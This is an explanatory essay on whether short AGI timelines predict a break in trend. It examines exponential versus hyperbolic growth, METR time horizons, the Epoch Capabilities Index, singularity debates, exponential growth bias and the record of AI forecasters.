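# Steep trend or break? Why near-term AGI forecasts feel like discontinuities, and whether the two can be told apart from inside

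## What is the difference between a steep trend and a break?

Artificial general intelligence (AGI) means AI systems that could do most of the intellectual work people now do. Some forecasters expect it within a few years, others much later, and at least one executive has suggested that it may already be here. Many short timelines, or forecasts that AGI will probably arrive within a few years, only extend a measured rate of progress, even though they sound like predictions that history is about to change course. Whether such a forecast predicts a break depends on how "break" is defined.

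### Metrics, trends and breaks

A metric is a quantity whose progress someone plots, such as the speed of a message, the efficiency of an engine or the score on a test. A trend is the rule that the metric has followed so far, stated as a curve with fixed parameters. Under exponential growth, the metric rises by a constant percentage per period, so the time it takes to double, called its doubling time, stays the same. Under hyperbolic growth, the doubling time shrinks so fast that the formula reaches infinity at a finite date. An S-curve looks exponential early on and later levels off towards a ceiling. In the table, all three start at 1 and roughly double in the first period.

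| Period (t) | Exponential: 2^t | Hyperbolic: (6/(6 − t))^4 | S-curve with a ceiling of 20 |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 1 | 1 | 1 |
| 1 | 2 | 2.1 | 1.9 |
| 2 | 4 | 5.1 | 3.5 |
| 3 | 8 | 16 | 5.9 |
| 4 | 16 | 81 | 9.1 |
| 5 | 32 | 1,296 | 12.5 |
| 6 | 64 | infinite | 15.4 |

Someone with noisy measurements could hardly tell the columns apart before period 2. The later differences are easier to see on a logarithmic scale, where multiplying by the same factor always covers the same distance up the axis. The step from 1 to 2 is therefore as tall as the step from 32 to 64. Exponential growth becomes a straight line, hyperbolic growth bends upwards and an S-curve bends downwards.

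A break is a departure from the trend that noise cannot explain. It can be a jump, a sudden gain in level measured in years of progress at the earlier rate. If a metric that doubles every year leaps from 8 to 64 overnight, then goes back to doubling every year, it has jumped three years. On a logarithmic chart, the new line is parallel to the old one but higher. A break can also be a change of slope, a lasting change in the rate of progress with no jump in level. If the same metric starts doubling every six months, the line is steeper from then on.

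These definitions don't depend on steepness or, strictly, on acceleration. In the hyperbolic column, the doubling time falls from about one period at the start to about a sixth of a period by period 5, but every number still follows the same formula. Whether a change counts as a break always depends on which curve was fitted to the earlier data. An analyst who had fitted an exponential would count levelling off as a break, while one who had fitted the right S-curve would not.

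### AGI and general-purpose technologies

OpenAI's Charter defines AGI as highly autonomous systems that outperform people at most economically valuable work. Business Standard's *OpenAI's GPT-6 Astra revives AGI debate as autonomy, cyber skills improve* explains that this definition requires both breadth across kinds of work and enough autonomy to do the work without a person directing every action. Second Thoughts' *Finally, A Way to Measure AI Progress; Everyone's Misreading It* instead takes AGI to mean AI that could replace most workers, or at least most remote workers.

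The choice can even determine whether AGI is already here. When OpenAI launched GPT-6 Astra in September 2026, its president, Greg Brockman, suggested that people might one day see the launch as the moment AGI was created. The ARC Prize Foundation, which runs one of the tests Astra did best on, replied that a top score in closed puzzle environments does not prove AGI, according to Live Science's *OpenAI claims we've entered the AGI era*.

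A general-purpose technology, such as steam power or electricity, spreads through most of the economy, keeps improving and prompts further inventions. AGI in the Charter's sense would be an obvious candidate, but the Charter defines it by ability rather than by how widely it has spread. A system could outperform people at most work on the day its developers finish it and still take years to reach most workplaces. In that case, a break in a metric of ability would not immediately show up in a metric of output.

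### Two ways of plotting AI progress

METR, a nonprofit in Berkeley, California, that evaluates AI systems, introduced the time horizon in *Measuring AI Ability to Complete Long Software Tasks* (2025). The metric is the length of task, in skilled-human time, that a model completes half the time. To compute it, METR pays professionals to attempt a set of tasks, mostly in software engineering, machine learning and cybersecurity, and for most tasks takes the geometric mean of the successful times as the task's length. An AI agent then attempts every task several times. Finally METR fits a logistic curve, in which the chance of success p falls smoothly as the human time t grows:

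p = 1 / (1 + (t/h)^β)

The parameter β sets how sharply success falls off, and h is the time horizon, the value of t at which the chance of success is one half. The same curve gives a shorter 80% horizon, which would be a quarter of h if β were 1.

Agents are typically several times faster than people on the tasks they complete, so a two-hour horizon does not mean that the agent works for two hours. It also does not mean that the agent has an even chance of success on every two-hour task. METR's *Task-Completion Time Horizons of Frontier AI Models* gives the example of GPT-5, which OpenAI released in August 2025. On tasks of 90 minutes to three hours, around its horizon at the time, GPT-5 succeeded in every run on about a third, failed in every run on another third, and had mixed results on the rest.

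The values have grown from about 4 minutes for GPT-4 (March 2023) to 40 minutes for o1 (December 2024) and 12 hours for Anthropic's Claude Opus 4.6 (February 2026), according to *Why it's getting harder to measure AI performance* (Lee, 2026). On a linear chart 12 centimetres tall, with Opus 4.6 at the top, GPT-4 would sit less than a millimetre above the axis.

The latest values are also the least certain. METR's confidence interval for Opus 4.6 runs from 5 to 66 hours, because the model solved some of the hardest tasks in the set, leaving METR few with which to measure its upper limit. In May 2026 METR added an early version of Anthropic's Claude Mythos Preview and warned that measurements above 16 hours are unreliable with its current tasks. On 20 November 2026, *AI R&D-relevant model capabilities are improving rapidly* (Kinniment, Shetty and colleagues, 2026) reported on METR's newer evaluations.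 These include much longer and more open-ended tasks, according to Newsroom America's *METR's Updated Time Horizon Plot Shows AI Gains Continue on Verifiable Tasks* (2026). Some abilities still follow an exponential path, but models remain weaker on tasks that call for judgment. When METR asked models to design new AI evaluations, its staff found none of the results useful.

The second metric, the Epoch Capabilities Index (ECI), comes from the research group Epoch AI. It addresses a different difficulty: models soon score close to 100% on any single benchmark, and two models are comparable only if someone has run both on the same test. Ho, Denain and colleagues (2025), in *A Rosetta Stone for AI Benchmarks*, joined many tests into one scale by assuming that each model m has a single capability C and each benchmark b a difficulty D and a slope α:

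score(m, b) = σ(α_b × (C_m − D_b))

The function σ is an S-curve from 0 to 100%. A model whose capability equals a benchmark's difficulty scores 50% on it. The researchers fitted all the unknowns together, using 1,324 scores of 179 models on 38 benchmarks. Because shifting or stretching the whole scale would fit the scores equally well, they fixed the scale by giving WinoGrande, a test of common-sense reasoning, a difficulty of 0 and a slope of 1. GPT-4's estimated capability is 1.60, so the formula predicts that it scores 83% on WinoGrande. GPT-5's is 2.65, which gives 93%. The fit doesn't use dates, yet the capability of the best models rose along a nearly straight line, by about 0.55 units a year.

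Epoch AI scales the published index so that Anthropic's Claude 3.5 Sonnet scores 130 and GPT-5 scores 150. In September 2026 it gave GPT-6 Astra a score of 167. OpenAI launched a successor, GPT-6.2 Astra, on 17 November, according to IBTimes UK's *OpenAI Launches GPT-6.2 Astra and Sol in ChatGPT Work* (2026). The ECI also illustrates what a change of slope would look like. The first reasoning models, which work through a problem at length before answering, appeared in September 2024. Since then, the best score has risen by 14 points a year, according to Epoch AI, compared with 6 points a year for models without that ability.

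A fixed gain in ECI points corresponds to multiplying the time horizon by a fixed factor. When Epoch AI launched the index, a gain of 5 points corresponded to roughly one doubling. Critics dispute how reliable either scale is. Fithian (2026), in *On the estimation and validity of AI time horizons*, finds the tenfold increase from 3 to 30 minutes much easier than the one from 30 minutes to 5 hours. *General capability—and capabilities generally—have no good y-axis* extends the doubt to every measure of AI capability.

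### A short timeline without a break

Suppose that the horizon simply goes on doubling. A working year has about 2,000 hours and a working month therefore about 167. Starting from the 12 hours of Claude Opus 4.6 in February 2026, the waiting time is

doubling time × log2(167/12) = doubling time × 3.8

If the horizon doubles every four months, close to the recent pace, it reaches a working month about 15 months later, in May 2027. If it doubles every seven months, METR's original figure for the years since 2019, that takes about 27 months, until spring 2028. If growth levels off at 100 hours, the horizon never reaches a working month.

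The starting point matters as much as the pace. With a four-month doubling time, the horizon would reach a working month 20 months after February 2026 if its true value then was 5 hours, but only 5 months after if it was 66 hours. Uncertainty about a single model therefore shifts the date by 15 months, more than the choice between the two doubling times does. Requiring a higher success rate also delays the date. Naam, in *The Most Important Charts in AI are Wrong*, puts the 80% horizon of Claude Mythos Preview at 4 hours in early 2026. Reaching a working month from there would take 5.4 doublings, or nearly 22 months with a four-month doubling time.

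Ho and colleagues offer another way to estimate the date. Their formula, exp(3.69 × C − 4.58), converts capability (C) into a time horizon, apparently in minutes, and gives GPT-5 a horizon of about three hours. A horizon of one working month corresponds to a capability of 3.74, which the best models would reach in the second half of 2027 if they improved by 0.55 units a year. The agreement is weaker evidence than it seems, because the researchers fitted the formula to METR's own horizons.

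These calculations contain no break, because at either pace the line on the logarithmic chart is equally straight and steep before and after the working month. Steady progress can still have sudden consequences when a metric passes a fixed level, which is called a threshold effect. For example, a firm whose only spare work comes in month-long projects gains nothing from a horizon of 80 hours but a great deal from one of 167 hours.

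METR found that an exponential fitted the horizons of models released between 2019 and March 2025 much better than a straight line or a hyperbola did. METR gives two reasons for not fitting an S-curve: it has seen no slowing, and until growth slows, small differences in the data produce very different estimates of the ceiling. These are good reasons not to draw a ceiling on the chart, but they are not evidence that growth won't level off.

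A time horizon of one working month does not amount to AGI. Equating the two requires a further assumption, which METR itself warns against taking for granted. METR's task times reflect how long a newcomer without background knowledge would need, which can be far longer than an experienced employee takes. The tasks come from a few technical fields. Most jobs also involve other people and results that no program can score.

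OpenAI's records of its own research show how much this can matter. OpenAI's *Research acceleration* (2026) reports that from March to October 2026, the estimated success rate of its coding agents rose from 23% to 46% on tasks that take humans two to four hours, and from 13% to 35% on tasks that take four to eight. On METR's tasks, a model with a 12-hour horizon would succeed more than half the time at both lengths. The comparison is rough because the models and the ways of estimating human time differ, but Naam finds a similar gap. He estimates that at 80% success, the horizon on real work is about 16 minutes at OpenAI and 9 at Google, respectively 33 and 41 times shorter than estimates derived from the ECI.

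A constant gap of that size would only add a delay of about 20 months at the faster pace, since a factor of 33 is about five doublings. Naam argues that the gap is widening. If he is right, the benchmark and the real work follow different trends, and adding a fixed delay to a date forecast from the benchmark would not give the right date for the real work.

### What forecasters expect

Most published forecasts differ in what they predict as well as when. In 2025 the AI Futures Project, a forecasting group, published a fast scenario called *AI 2027*. According to Naam, it had AI completing software tasks more than a year long by the end of 2027. Reaching that point from the task lengths AI could handle in early 2026 would require those lengths to double roughly every two to three months, which is faster than the recent trend. The scenario therefore predicts a change of slope, unless the trend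 was hyperbolic all along. Naam adds that the group's leaders have since revised their forecasts but still expect very rapid change fairly soon.

The usual mechanism in such scenarios is recursive self-improvement, in which AI systems develop their own successors. According to The Indian Express' *How is Anthropic using AI to speed up its own development*, METR reported in November 2026 that progress at Anthropic since October 2025 had run at an estimated 1.9 times its earlier rate. In *AI R&D Is Accelerating Towards Potential RSI in 2027*, thezvi wrote that a naive extrapolation from there puts full recursive self-improvement less than a year away, but acknowledged that the estimates could be wrong or that bottlenecks could appear.

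A forecast can be nearly as short without any of this. *METR Time Horizons*, a commentary on METR's January 2026 figures, estimates that the horizon is growing about tenfold a year. The only break it expects is a return to a slower pace in 2026 or 2027, yet it still treats the current rate as suggesting a median of three years to AGI.

Not everyone infers from the horizon trend that AGI will arrive soon. According to Second Thoughts, METR's original study has little bearing on AGI, except as evidence against the most aggressive forecasts. A demanding definition of AGI also leads to later forecasts. If AGI means outperforming the best professionals in every desk job, someone could place it decades away and still expect agents to handle month-long software projects in 2028.

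A late date does not require a slowdown either. If the starting point is Naam's 16 minutes in October 2026, and AGI requires 80% success on tasks that take a full working year, then AGI is 13 doublings away. At seven months per doubling it arrives in 2034, and at a year per doubling in 2039, with the trend a straight line in both cases. The date of AGI is a separate question from whether a break occurs, since an early or late date is coherent with or without one.

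| | No break | A break |
|---|---|---|
| **AGI soon** | The horizon keeps doubling every four to seven months, and reliable month-long tasks turn out to be nearly enough. | AI systems speed up AI research, doubling times shorten, and AGI arrives ahead of the old trend. |
| **AGI late** | Growth keeps its pace, but AGI needs success on messy, year-long work, where today's horizon is minutes. | Growth stalls well short of AGI, and a new method restarts it decades later. |

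## Why does every point on an exponential curve look like the turning point?

On a logarithmic chart, no point on an exponential stands out. On a linear chart, the same numbers look flat for years and then shoot up, with a bend that always seems to lie just before the present. A little algebra shows that the bend comes from the chart.

### Why an exponential has no knee

Write the metric as f(t) = A × 2^(t/d), where d is the doubling time. Then

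f(t + s) = 2^(s/d) × f(t)

f(T − u) / f(T) = 2^(−u/d)

The first line shows that moving s years along the curve only multiplies every value by the same constant. A linear chart is normally scaled to fit its highest value, which cancels the constant. The second line gives the curve's height u years before the chart's right-hand edge, as a share of the full height. This share does not depend on T, the date at the edge, so two charts of equal width, one ending in 1900 and the other in 2026, would show the same curve and differ only in the numbers on their axes.

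A quantity that doubles every four months doubles three times a year. At any point on the curve, its level a year earlier was one-eighth of the current level, so the other seven-eighths was added in the last twelve months.

| Year | Level at year's end | Added during the year | Share of the level added that year |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 8 | 7 | 87.5% |
| 2 | 64 | 56 | 87.5% |
| 3 | 512 | 448 | 87.5% |
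| 4 | 4,096 | 3,584 | 87.5% |

At the end of year 2, someone could truthfully say that the past year had brought seven times as much progress as all of earlier history. Someone else could truthfully say the same at the end of year 4, when year 2 would look like part of the flat stretch.

In *The Singularity Is Near*, the inventor Ray Kurzweil (2005) calls the apparent bend the "knee of the curve". He defines it as the stage at which an exponential trend becomes noticeable, and writes that technology was just beginning to reach it. The blogger amitp (2005) objected that exponential curves have no knees, and quoted the investor Steve Jurvetson as saying that if the chart is redrawn five years later, the knee will have moved forward five years.

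Suppose the knee is the point where the curve climbs at 45 degrees on a square chart. If the chart is W years wide and the doubling time is d years, the knee lies d × log2(0.69 × W/d) years before the right-hand edge. For a four-month doubling time and a ten-year chart, that is about a year and a half, whatever the final year. Stretching the chart to twenty years moves the knee only four months further from the edge.

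In his post, amitp wrongly called exponentials "scale-free". A reader pointed out that they have a time scale, the doubling time. An account that earns 1% a year doubles about once in an 80-year lifetime, whereas a metric that doubles every four months would double about 240 times. So someone who finds progress fast may be right, but it was just as fast, in doublings per year, when the curve looked flat.

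### A singularity that is always near

The technological singularity is a supposed point at which technology starts to change too fast for anyone to foresee what follows. Kurzweil expects it in 2045. The writer Kevin Kelly replied in 2006 with *The Singularity Is Always Near*, an essay on his blog, The Technium. If the singularity is the nearly vertical part of an exponential on a linear chart, he argues, then it appears at whatever date the chart ends, so later observers will see it at a later date. Kelly reposted the essay in 2026 because he thought the illusion persisted.

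Kelly later added a set of drawings by Philip Winston. In the first, progress appears to go vertical in 30 years. Winston then extends the same curve by ten years, and the part that had looked vertical looks much flatter, while a new steep section appears at the end. Extending the curve again has the same effect. If the quantity doubled every two years, each extension would shrink the old peak to 1/32 of the chart's height. The last drawing uses a logarithmic scale, on which no part of the curve looks vertical.

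In *The Gentle Singularity* (2025), OpenAI chief executive Sam Altman writes that exponential progress always looks "vertical looking forward and flat going backwards, but it's one smooth curve". The asymmetry follows from the formula. If a quantity doubles every four months and now stands at 1, it will grow by 7 over the next year, but it grew by only 0.875 over the past year. Altman invites readers to remember how a prediction of near-AGI by 2025 would have sounded in 2020, and to compare that with how the five years actually felt.

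### What the log-log chart can show

Kelly's other argument is weaker. It concerns the "Countdown to Singularity" chart in Kurzweil's book, which plots major events from the origin of life to the personal computer. The horizontal axis shows how many years ago each event happened, and the vertical axis shows how many years passed before the next one. Both axes are logarithmic, and the events fall close to a straight line. Two billion years separate the origin of life from complex cells, and fourteen years separate the personal computer from the World Wide Web. In both cases the gap is roughly half the time between the earlier event and the drawing of the chart.

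The line on Kurzweil's chart stops about 30 years before his book was published. In Washington Monthly's *The Singularity* (2005), Kevin Drum extended it to the previous month and found that world-changing inventions should by then have been arriving about once a week. Kevin Kelly concluded that any log-log graph has a singularity at time zero, which is always now. He writes that if Benjamin Franklin had drawn the chart in 1800, it would have put the singularity in 1800.

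Kelly is right that the axis makes the present special. Each step to the right divides the time left before "now" by ten, from 100 years to 10 to 1, without ever reaching zero. If the line stays straight, the gaps between events must therefore shrink to nothing at whatever date the chart-maker calls "now". The old events can't show whether that date is right, because life began about four billion years before both 1800 and 2005.

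But the claim fails for exponential growth. On these axes an exponential flattens out as it approaches the present, since today's value is an ordinary finite number. A straight line that rises without limit represents hyperbolic growth. Franklin's chart would not have matched Kurzweil's either. If each gap between events had been half the time left until 2005, the gaps just before 1800 would have been about a century long, and Franklin's line would have levelled off there. To keep it straight, he would have had to fill his list with events from his own lifetime.

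People may well remember fewer events the further back they look. If a chart-maker does this, the chart can show a straight line even when events happened at a steady rate. Kurzweil replies that fifteen lists from different sources produce the same trend. That rules out a personal quirk, but not a bias towards the recent past that all the lists share.

Kurzweil rejected the extension itself, telling Drum by email that a logarithmic axis of time before the present cannot run into the future, so the chart only demonstrates past acceleration. To forecast, one has to plot the gaps against ordinary calendar time. The physicist Theodore Modis, who had merged the lists into 28 milestones, has since made such a comparison. He reports in *Forecasting the Growth of Complexity and Change* that an exponential trend predicted new milestones in 2008, 2015 and 2018, but none appeared. His conclusion depends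 on what counts as a milestone, a problem the chart shares.

### Can people inside a transition notice it?

Kelly also claims that people living through a technological transition cannot perceive it at all. He imagines a group around a campfire 100,000 years ago, where one person announces that they are all talking and the others have no idea what he means. He thinks this scene could never have happened, because people recognise such a change only after it has happened.

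Kelly's claim that transitions are imperceptible from inside is hard to reconcile with his claim that a singularity always seems imminent. Together, they imply that people keep sensing a break that isn't there but sense nothing when one comes. Both can be true only if the first is about changes in how society or thought works, which give no warning, and the second is about the steepness of a chart, which always looks alarming. In that case, the sense of imminence is not evidence for or against a coming break, so Kelly's conclusion that the singularity "never comes" doesn't follow. His evidence for imperceptibility is also thin, consisting mostly of the campfire and an analogy with neurons that cannot perceive the mind they form.

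A reader of the 2026 repost objected that even if no point on a curve is special as a rate of growth, a phase transition could still occur. When water freezes, for example, its temperature falls smoothly but the water changes abruptly at a particular temperature. In a reply that appears to be his, Kelly agreed that he had not separated rapid growth from phase transition, and allowed that a phase transition could come "any day now".

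### Fixed scales make some stretches matter more

An exponential curve has no knee unless it is compared with something outside it. In *Response to 'The Singularity Is Always Near'*, Kurzweil (2006) concedes that an exponential mathematically "looks the same everywhere." He also denies that he ever meant the Singularity to be a point of infinity. He compares it to the event horizon of a black hole, a boundary where densities are finite but past which an outside observer can hardly see.

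In his account, smooth growth becomes explosive when it reaches levels that transform the world. When the Arpanet, the forerunner of the internet, grew from 10,000 nodes to 80,000 in three years, only a few thousand scientists cared. Ten years later the network went from 10 million to 80 million. The two stretches are identical on a logarithmic chart, but the second changed daily life for far more people because it added a thousand times as many nodes to a world whose population had grown far less.

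Physical limits provide another such scale. In a parable from Kurzweil's book, a lake owner goes on holiday when lily pads cover less than 1% of the water. Seven doublings later, they cover all of it and the fish are dead. The last seven doublings matter far more than the previous seven only because the lake is finite.

METR's time horizon is measured in human working time, and some lengths of time matter more to people than others. Going from a one-second task to a one-hour task takes 11.8 doublings, and going from one hour to a working year of 2,000 hours takes 11.0. The first increase is slightly larger on a logarithmic chart, but an employer would care much more about the second. Another 5.3 doublings would reach a 40-year career, beyond which no single person could finish the task. Steady progress past a human level of skill can have threshold effects for the same reason.

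One of amitp's readers proposed defining the knee as the point where a trend begins to affect most people's daily lives. Such a point can exist, but its date depends on facts about people as well as on the curve. The reader admitted that it is hard to define formally and would be a shaky basis for predictions.

Altman's more recent remarks depend on a fixed scale of this kind. In July 2026 he said in a podcast that "we are now, like, in the singularity" and that "this is the moment" (Quiroz-Gutierrez, 2026, *Sam Altman thinks the singularity is already here*). A smooth exponential has the same shape around July 2026 as around any other date. Brian Jackson, a research director at Info-Tech Research Group, disagreed with Altman using a standard that does not depend on the curve. He said AI systems would have to set their own goals and sustain themselves, and they did neither.

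People can also make the opposite mistake of assuming that because growth has limits, it must be about to stop. All exponentials eventually become S-curves, but Astral Codex Ten's *The Sigmoids Won't Save You* warns that this need not happen at the moment someone analyses them. A forecaster who claims that growth will level off where the chart ends also needs evidence beyond the fact that the data stop there.

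### Hyperbolic growth has an end date of its own

The algebra gives a different result for a hyperbola. Write it as f(t) = A/(T − t)^k, where T is now the date at which the formula reaches infinity. Shifting the curve in time changes T, and no rescaling of the vertical axis can undo that. The doubling time at any moment is

d(t) = (T − t) × (1 − 2^(−1/k))

which is a fixed share of the time left. If k is 1, the share is one half. With 100 years to go, the next doublings take 50 years, 25, 12.5 and so on, and all of them together fit into the century. An observer who has measured the first two can work out that 25 years remain. One who arrives later and measures 12.5 and 6.25 years will calculate the same final date. On an exponential, by contrast, each would see a cliff at the edge of their own chart.

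Shrinking doubling times alone don't establish such a date. *The Law of Accelerating Returns* (Kurzweil, 2001) reports that computer speed per dollar doubled every three years between 1910 and 1950, every two years until 1966, and every year by the time of writing. Kurzweil calls this a double exponential because the growth rate itself grows exponentially. Its doubling time shrinks by a constant factor per year, whereas a hyperbola's shrinks by a constant factor per doubling, so only the hyperbola reaches infinity at a finite date. On a logarithmic chart, a double exponential becomes an ordinary exponential curve, so the illusory knee reappears.

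In Princeton CITP's *Why the Singularity is Not a Singularity*, the computer scientist Ed Felten argues that almost nothing in the natural or human world grows faster than exponentially, and he doubts that anything real grows hyperbolically for long. The AI researcher Paul Christiano replied in the comments that human population once grew at 0.001% a year, then at 0.01%, 0.1% and 1%, which correspond to doubling times of roughly 70,000, 7,000, 700 and 70 years. He agreed that limits must eventually stop the acceleration. A hyperbolic fit can give a wrong date, as with Heinz von Foerster's population equation, which pointed to 13 November 2026. But the mistake in such cases is assuming that the trend will continue, and data can expose that mistake.

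An analyst has to compare doubling times from different periods or check how well each curve predicts new data to tell the shapes apart. Epoch AI's *Have AI Capabilities Accelerated?* (2026) takes the second approach. It fits several curves, including a straight line and a hyperbola, to four metrics of AI capability and scores each curve on data left out of the fit.

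## Why does steady progress still take people by surprise?

Most people judge growth by eye instead of fitting a curve, and psychologists have known since the 1970s that this works badly. Analysts are often surprised too, though not always for the same reason.

### How intuition shrinks compound growth

Exponential growth bias is the tendency to underestimate compound growth when extrapolating by intuition. In 1975 the psychologists Willem Wagenaar and Sabato Sagaria showed people a pollution index with values of 3, 7, 20, 55 and 148 for the years 1970 to 1974, and asked them to estimate its value in 1979. Each number is about 2.7 times the one before, so continuing the pattern gives about 22,000. According to Teichman and Zamir (2022), 90% of the participants gave less than half the correct answer, and two-thirds gave less than a tenth.

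Wagenaar and Timmers, in *Extrapolation of exponential time series is not enhanced by having more data*, describe the error with a simple model. People multiply by the same factor every year, which is the right rule, but their factor is far too small. Where a series really grows by a factor of e^b each year, they use

α × e^(βb)

with α at or slightly above 1 and β typically below 0.2. For the pollution index, b is 1 and the true factor is 2.72. If α is 1 and β is 0.2, the factor shrinks to 1.22, and five steps from 148 lead to only about 400. Simply adding the last year's rise of 93 five more times would give 613.

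However, an exponential isn't the only curve that fits five numbers. Another psychologist, G. V. Jones, suggested in 1977 that people fit the simplest polynomial instead. A fourth-degree polynomial passes exactly through the five values of the pollution index and reaches 4,353 in 1979, less than half the answer counted as correct. This makes the 90% figure look less damning, but two-thirds of the participants gave answers of about half the polynomial's value or less.

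Wagenaar and Timmers tested the polynomial theory in 1978 on 128 psychology students in Leiden. They showed different groups the same rise from 3 to 148 as three, five or seven numbers, and told them to assume that growth would continue uninhibited. A polynomial through more points climbs faster, so the theory predicts that students who saw seven numbers would give higher forecasts than those who saw three. But their forecasts were about a third as high. The researchers had expected this because they thought people judge growth by the first few differences between neighbouring numbers, which shrink as the numbers become more closely spaced.

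The COVID-19 pandemic let researchers test the bias on growth that people were living through. For *Correcting misperceptions of exponential coronavirus growth increases support for social distancing*, Lammers, Crusius and Gast (2020) asked Americans in March 2020 to guess the number of coronavirus cases on each of the previous five days, which required no forecasting. The average answers rose in almost a straight line. They were too high for the first three days and too low for the last two, and understated the growth over the period by 45.7%.

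### What reduces the error

Earlier research had suggested that the bias was hard to correct, but Lammers and colleagues reduced it. In their second study, some participants first read a short warning that US cases were doubling every three days and that many people wrongly imagine steady growth. The warning brought their estimates of past cases closer to the true curve but removed only part of the error.

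In the third study, participants learned the current number of cases and that it doubled every three days, then estimated the number 15 days later. Five doublings would produce 32 times as many cases. Participants who first wrote down four intermediate estimates, three days apart, gave final estimates 173% higher than those who estimated only the final number.

Small steps alone don't explain the improvement. In Wagenaar's experiments, people who extrapolated year by year did no better than people who extrapolated in a single step, because they applied the same underestimated growth factor each year. In the pandemic study, each step lasted exactly one doubling time, so participants only had to double the previous number.

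Schonger and Sele (2021), in *Intuition and exponential growth*, directly compared the two ways of describing growth by asking participants how far an epidemic would spread in 30 days. The correct answer was about a million cases. Among participants told that cases grew by 26% a day, 90% showed the bias, and the median answer was 15,000. Among those told that cases doubled every three days, which is almost the same rate, 67% showed the bias, and the median answer was 256,000. When cases doubled every eight days, giving participants the doubling time instead of the daily growth rate reduced the share of biased answers from 65% to 41%.

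Inverting the numbers can also help. A table can show population growth as a rising number of people per square kilometre or as a falling amount of land per person. Timmers and Wagenaar (1977), in *Inverse statistics and misperception of exponential growth*, found that people extrapolated falling series much better than rising ones. With numerical series, about a quarter of them gave the mathematically correct kind of answer.

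Logarithmic charts are a less reliable remedy. In *Anticipating trajectories of exponential growth*, Hutzler, Richlan and colleagues (2021) showed 122 volunteers the first 20 days of imaginary epidemics and asked how many cases there would be on day 30. The volunteers saw each epidemic on both linear and logarithmic charts, with vertical axes that ended at either 1,000 or 10,000 cases. When cases grew by an average of 31% a day, estimates from logarithmic charts were close to the true value. At 34%, they were better than estimates from linear charts, but most of the advantage disappeared at faster rates. The only clearly worse combination was a linear axis ending at 10,000, on which the early rise looks almost flat.

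*Is my visualization better than yours?*, a 2023 experiment, found a drawback to logarithmic charts as well. Participants had trouble reading values from one because they treated its small tick marks as evenly spaced. The logarithmic chart was more helpful when they had to compare curves and predict future growth, a task on which about 40% of those with a linear chart chose the wrong answer. On another question, participants underestimated growth on the linear chart and overestimated it on the logarithmic one. Charts of AI progress are often logarithmic, so their readers could expect too much.

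People also strongly overestimate the accuracy of their intuitive answers, as Cordes, Foltice and Langer found in *Misperception of Exponential Growth*. The paper distinguishes arithmetic problems, which a pocket calculator can solve, from conceptual ones, such as misunderstanding how exponential growth works. People who are confident in a wrong answer have little reason to check it, even when a calculator would correct it.

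A low estimate can still be a good forecast, though. Schonger and Sele point out that real growth usually meets limits, so an S-curve may describe the long run better than an exponential. Someone who underestimates the exponential may then make a more accurate forecast than someone who calculates it correctly.

### Forecasters' record on AI

Foundation for American Innovation's *empiricists vs extrapolators* attributes repeated underestimates of AI progress to "exponential blindness". This may explain the public's surprise, but it explains less well why forecasters are surprised when they know the doubling time and can calculate. Many of them also predict scores capped at 100%, which can't grow exponentially for long.

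In August 2021 Jacob Steinhardt, a machine-learning researcher at the University of California, Berkeley, organised a forecasting contest on four AI benchmarks. One was MATH, a set of problems from school mathematics competitions, on which the best published score was 6.9%. The forecasters expected 12.7% by 30 June 2022, but the best system scored 50.3%. On MMLU, a multiple-choice test covering many academic and professional subjects, they expected 57.1% and the result was 67.5%. Progress was slower than they expected on a test of whether image classifiers can withstand deliberate tampering.

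The MATH result came from Minerva, a model Google announced in the last days before the deadline. If Google had waited another week, the best published score would have been far lower, and the same forecasters would probably have looked too optimistic. The contest is evidence that they underestimated what was possible, but a single deadline is a poor measure of how far they were from the underlying trend.

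The Forecasting Research Institute, which surveys AI experts and experienced forecasters, reported similar errors in 2026. Progress on LiveCodeBench Pro Hard, the most difficult part of a competitive-programming benchmark, was faster than forecast. When researchers introduced the benchmark in 2025, the best model solved none of its hard problems. In May 2026, seven months early, AI systems also reached the 80% time horizon that forecasters had expected at the end of the year. If the horizon kept doubling every four months, it would be more than three times the forecast by December.

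People can also be surprised by how slow progress is. On Metaculus, a public forecasting platform, the expected date of "weakly general AI" moved later between 2025 and 2026. The question requires a single system to pass a form of the Turing test, resolve ambiguous sentences using common sense, do well on the mathematics section of a US college entrance exam and learn the video game *Montezuma's Revenge* from limited play.

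Part of the shift to later dates may have had little to do with AI ability, because the question can't resolve until someone tests one system on all four tasks, and developers have little commercial reason to do that. Even so, the shift shows that forecasters don't always underestimate progress and then move their dates earlier.

Second Thoughts' *The AI Progress Paradox*, written when GPT-4 was new, offers an explanation for why people underestimate how much work remains. People can see the full size of some problems only after solving parts of them. Engineers couldn't learn much about how self-driving cars would handle rubbish blowing across a road until the cars could stay in lane, or about emergency vehicles until the cars had driven many more miles. One driverless car drove into wet concrete at a construction site. The cars had improved enormously in the 16 years since a promising competition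 in 2007, but they still weren't ready for general use.

On this view, AI can pass one test after another while AGI still seems just as far away, because a benchmark's goal is fixed but people discover what AGI requires as they go. But the essay also claimed that the tasks AI was then mastering took people only a few minutes. Time horizons have since reached several hours, which has weakened that part of the argument. Progress can make the problem look bigger and still bring AGI closer, if the remaining work grows more slowly than AI completes it.

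### Steady engines and sudden consequences

People can predict a metric correctly and still be surprised by its consequences. Andy Jones, a researcher at Anthropic, makes this argument in his December 2025 essay "Horses". He writes that engines improved by about 20% a decade for two centuries, with no noticeable effect on horses for the first 120 years. Then about 90% of the horses disappeared within a generation. Chess programs gained about 50 Elo points a year for 40 years. Over one decade, a grandmaster went from winning nine games out of ten against them to losing nine out of ten.

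This is a threshold effect, and chess makes it easy to calculate. Elo ratings are a scale of playing strength. If a player's rating is D points above the opponent's, the player's expected score per game is

E = 1 / (1 + 10^(−D/400))

where a win counts as 1 and a draw as one half. An expected score of 90% requires a lead of 400 × log10(9), or about 382 points, and a score of 10% means trailing by the same amount. The full swing is about 763 points. At 50 points a year it takes just over 15 years, not ten. Ten years of progress would take the grandmaster from 90% to about 34%.

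The table shows the expected score of a human player whose own rating stays the same while the program gains 50 points a year.

| Years before or after equality | Human's lead in Elo points | Human's expected score |
|---|---|---|
| 15 before | 750 | 98.7% |
| 10 before | 500 | 94.7% |
| 5 before | 250 | 80.8% |
| Equality | 0 | 50.0% |
| 5 after | −250 | 19.2% |
| 10 after | −500 | 5.3% |
| 15 after | −750 | 1.3% |

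The program improves by 250 points every five years. In the first five years, the human's expected score falls by only 4 percentage points, which a player could easily blame on a bad season. In the last five years before the two are equal, it falls by 31. So Jones is right that steady improvement can change results quickly after years of little visible effect, though the change takes 50% longer than he claims.

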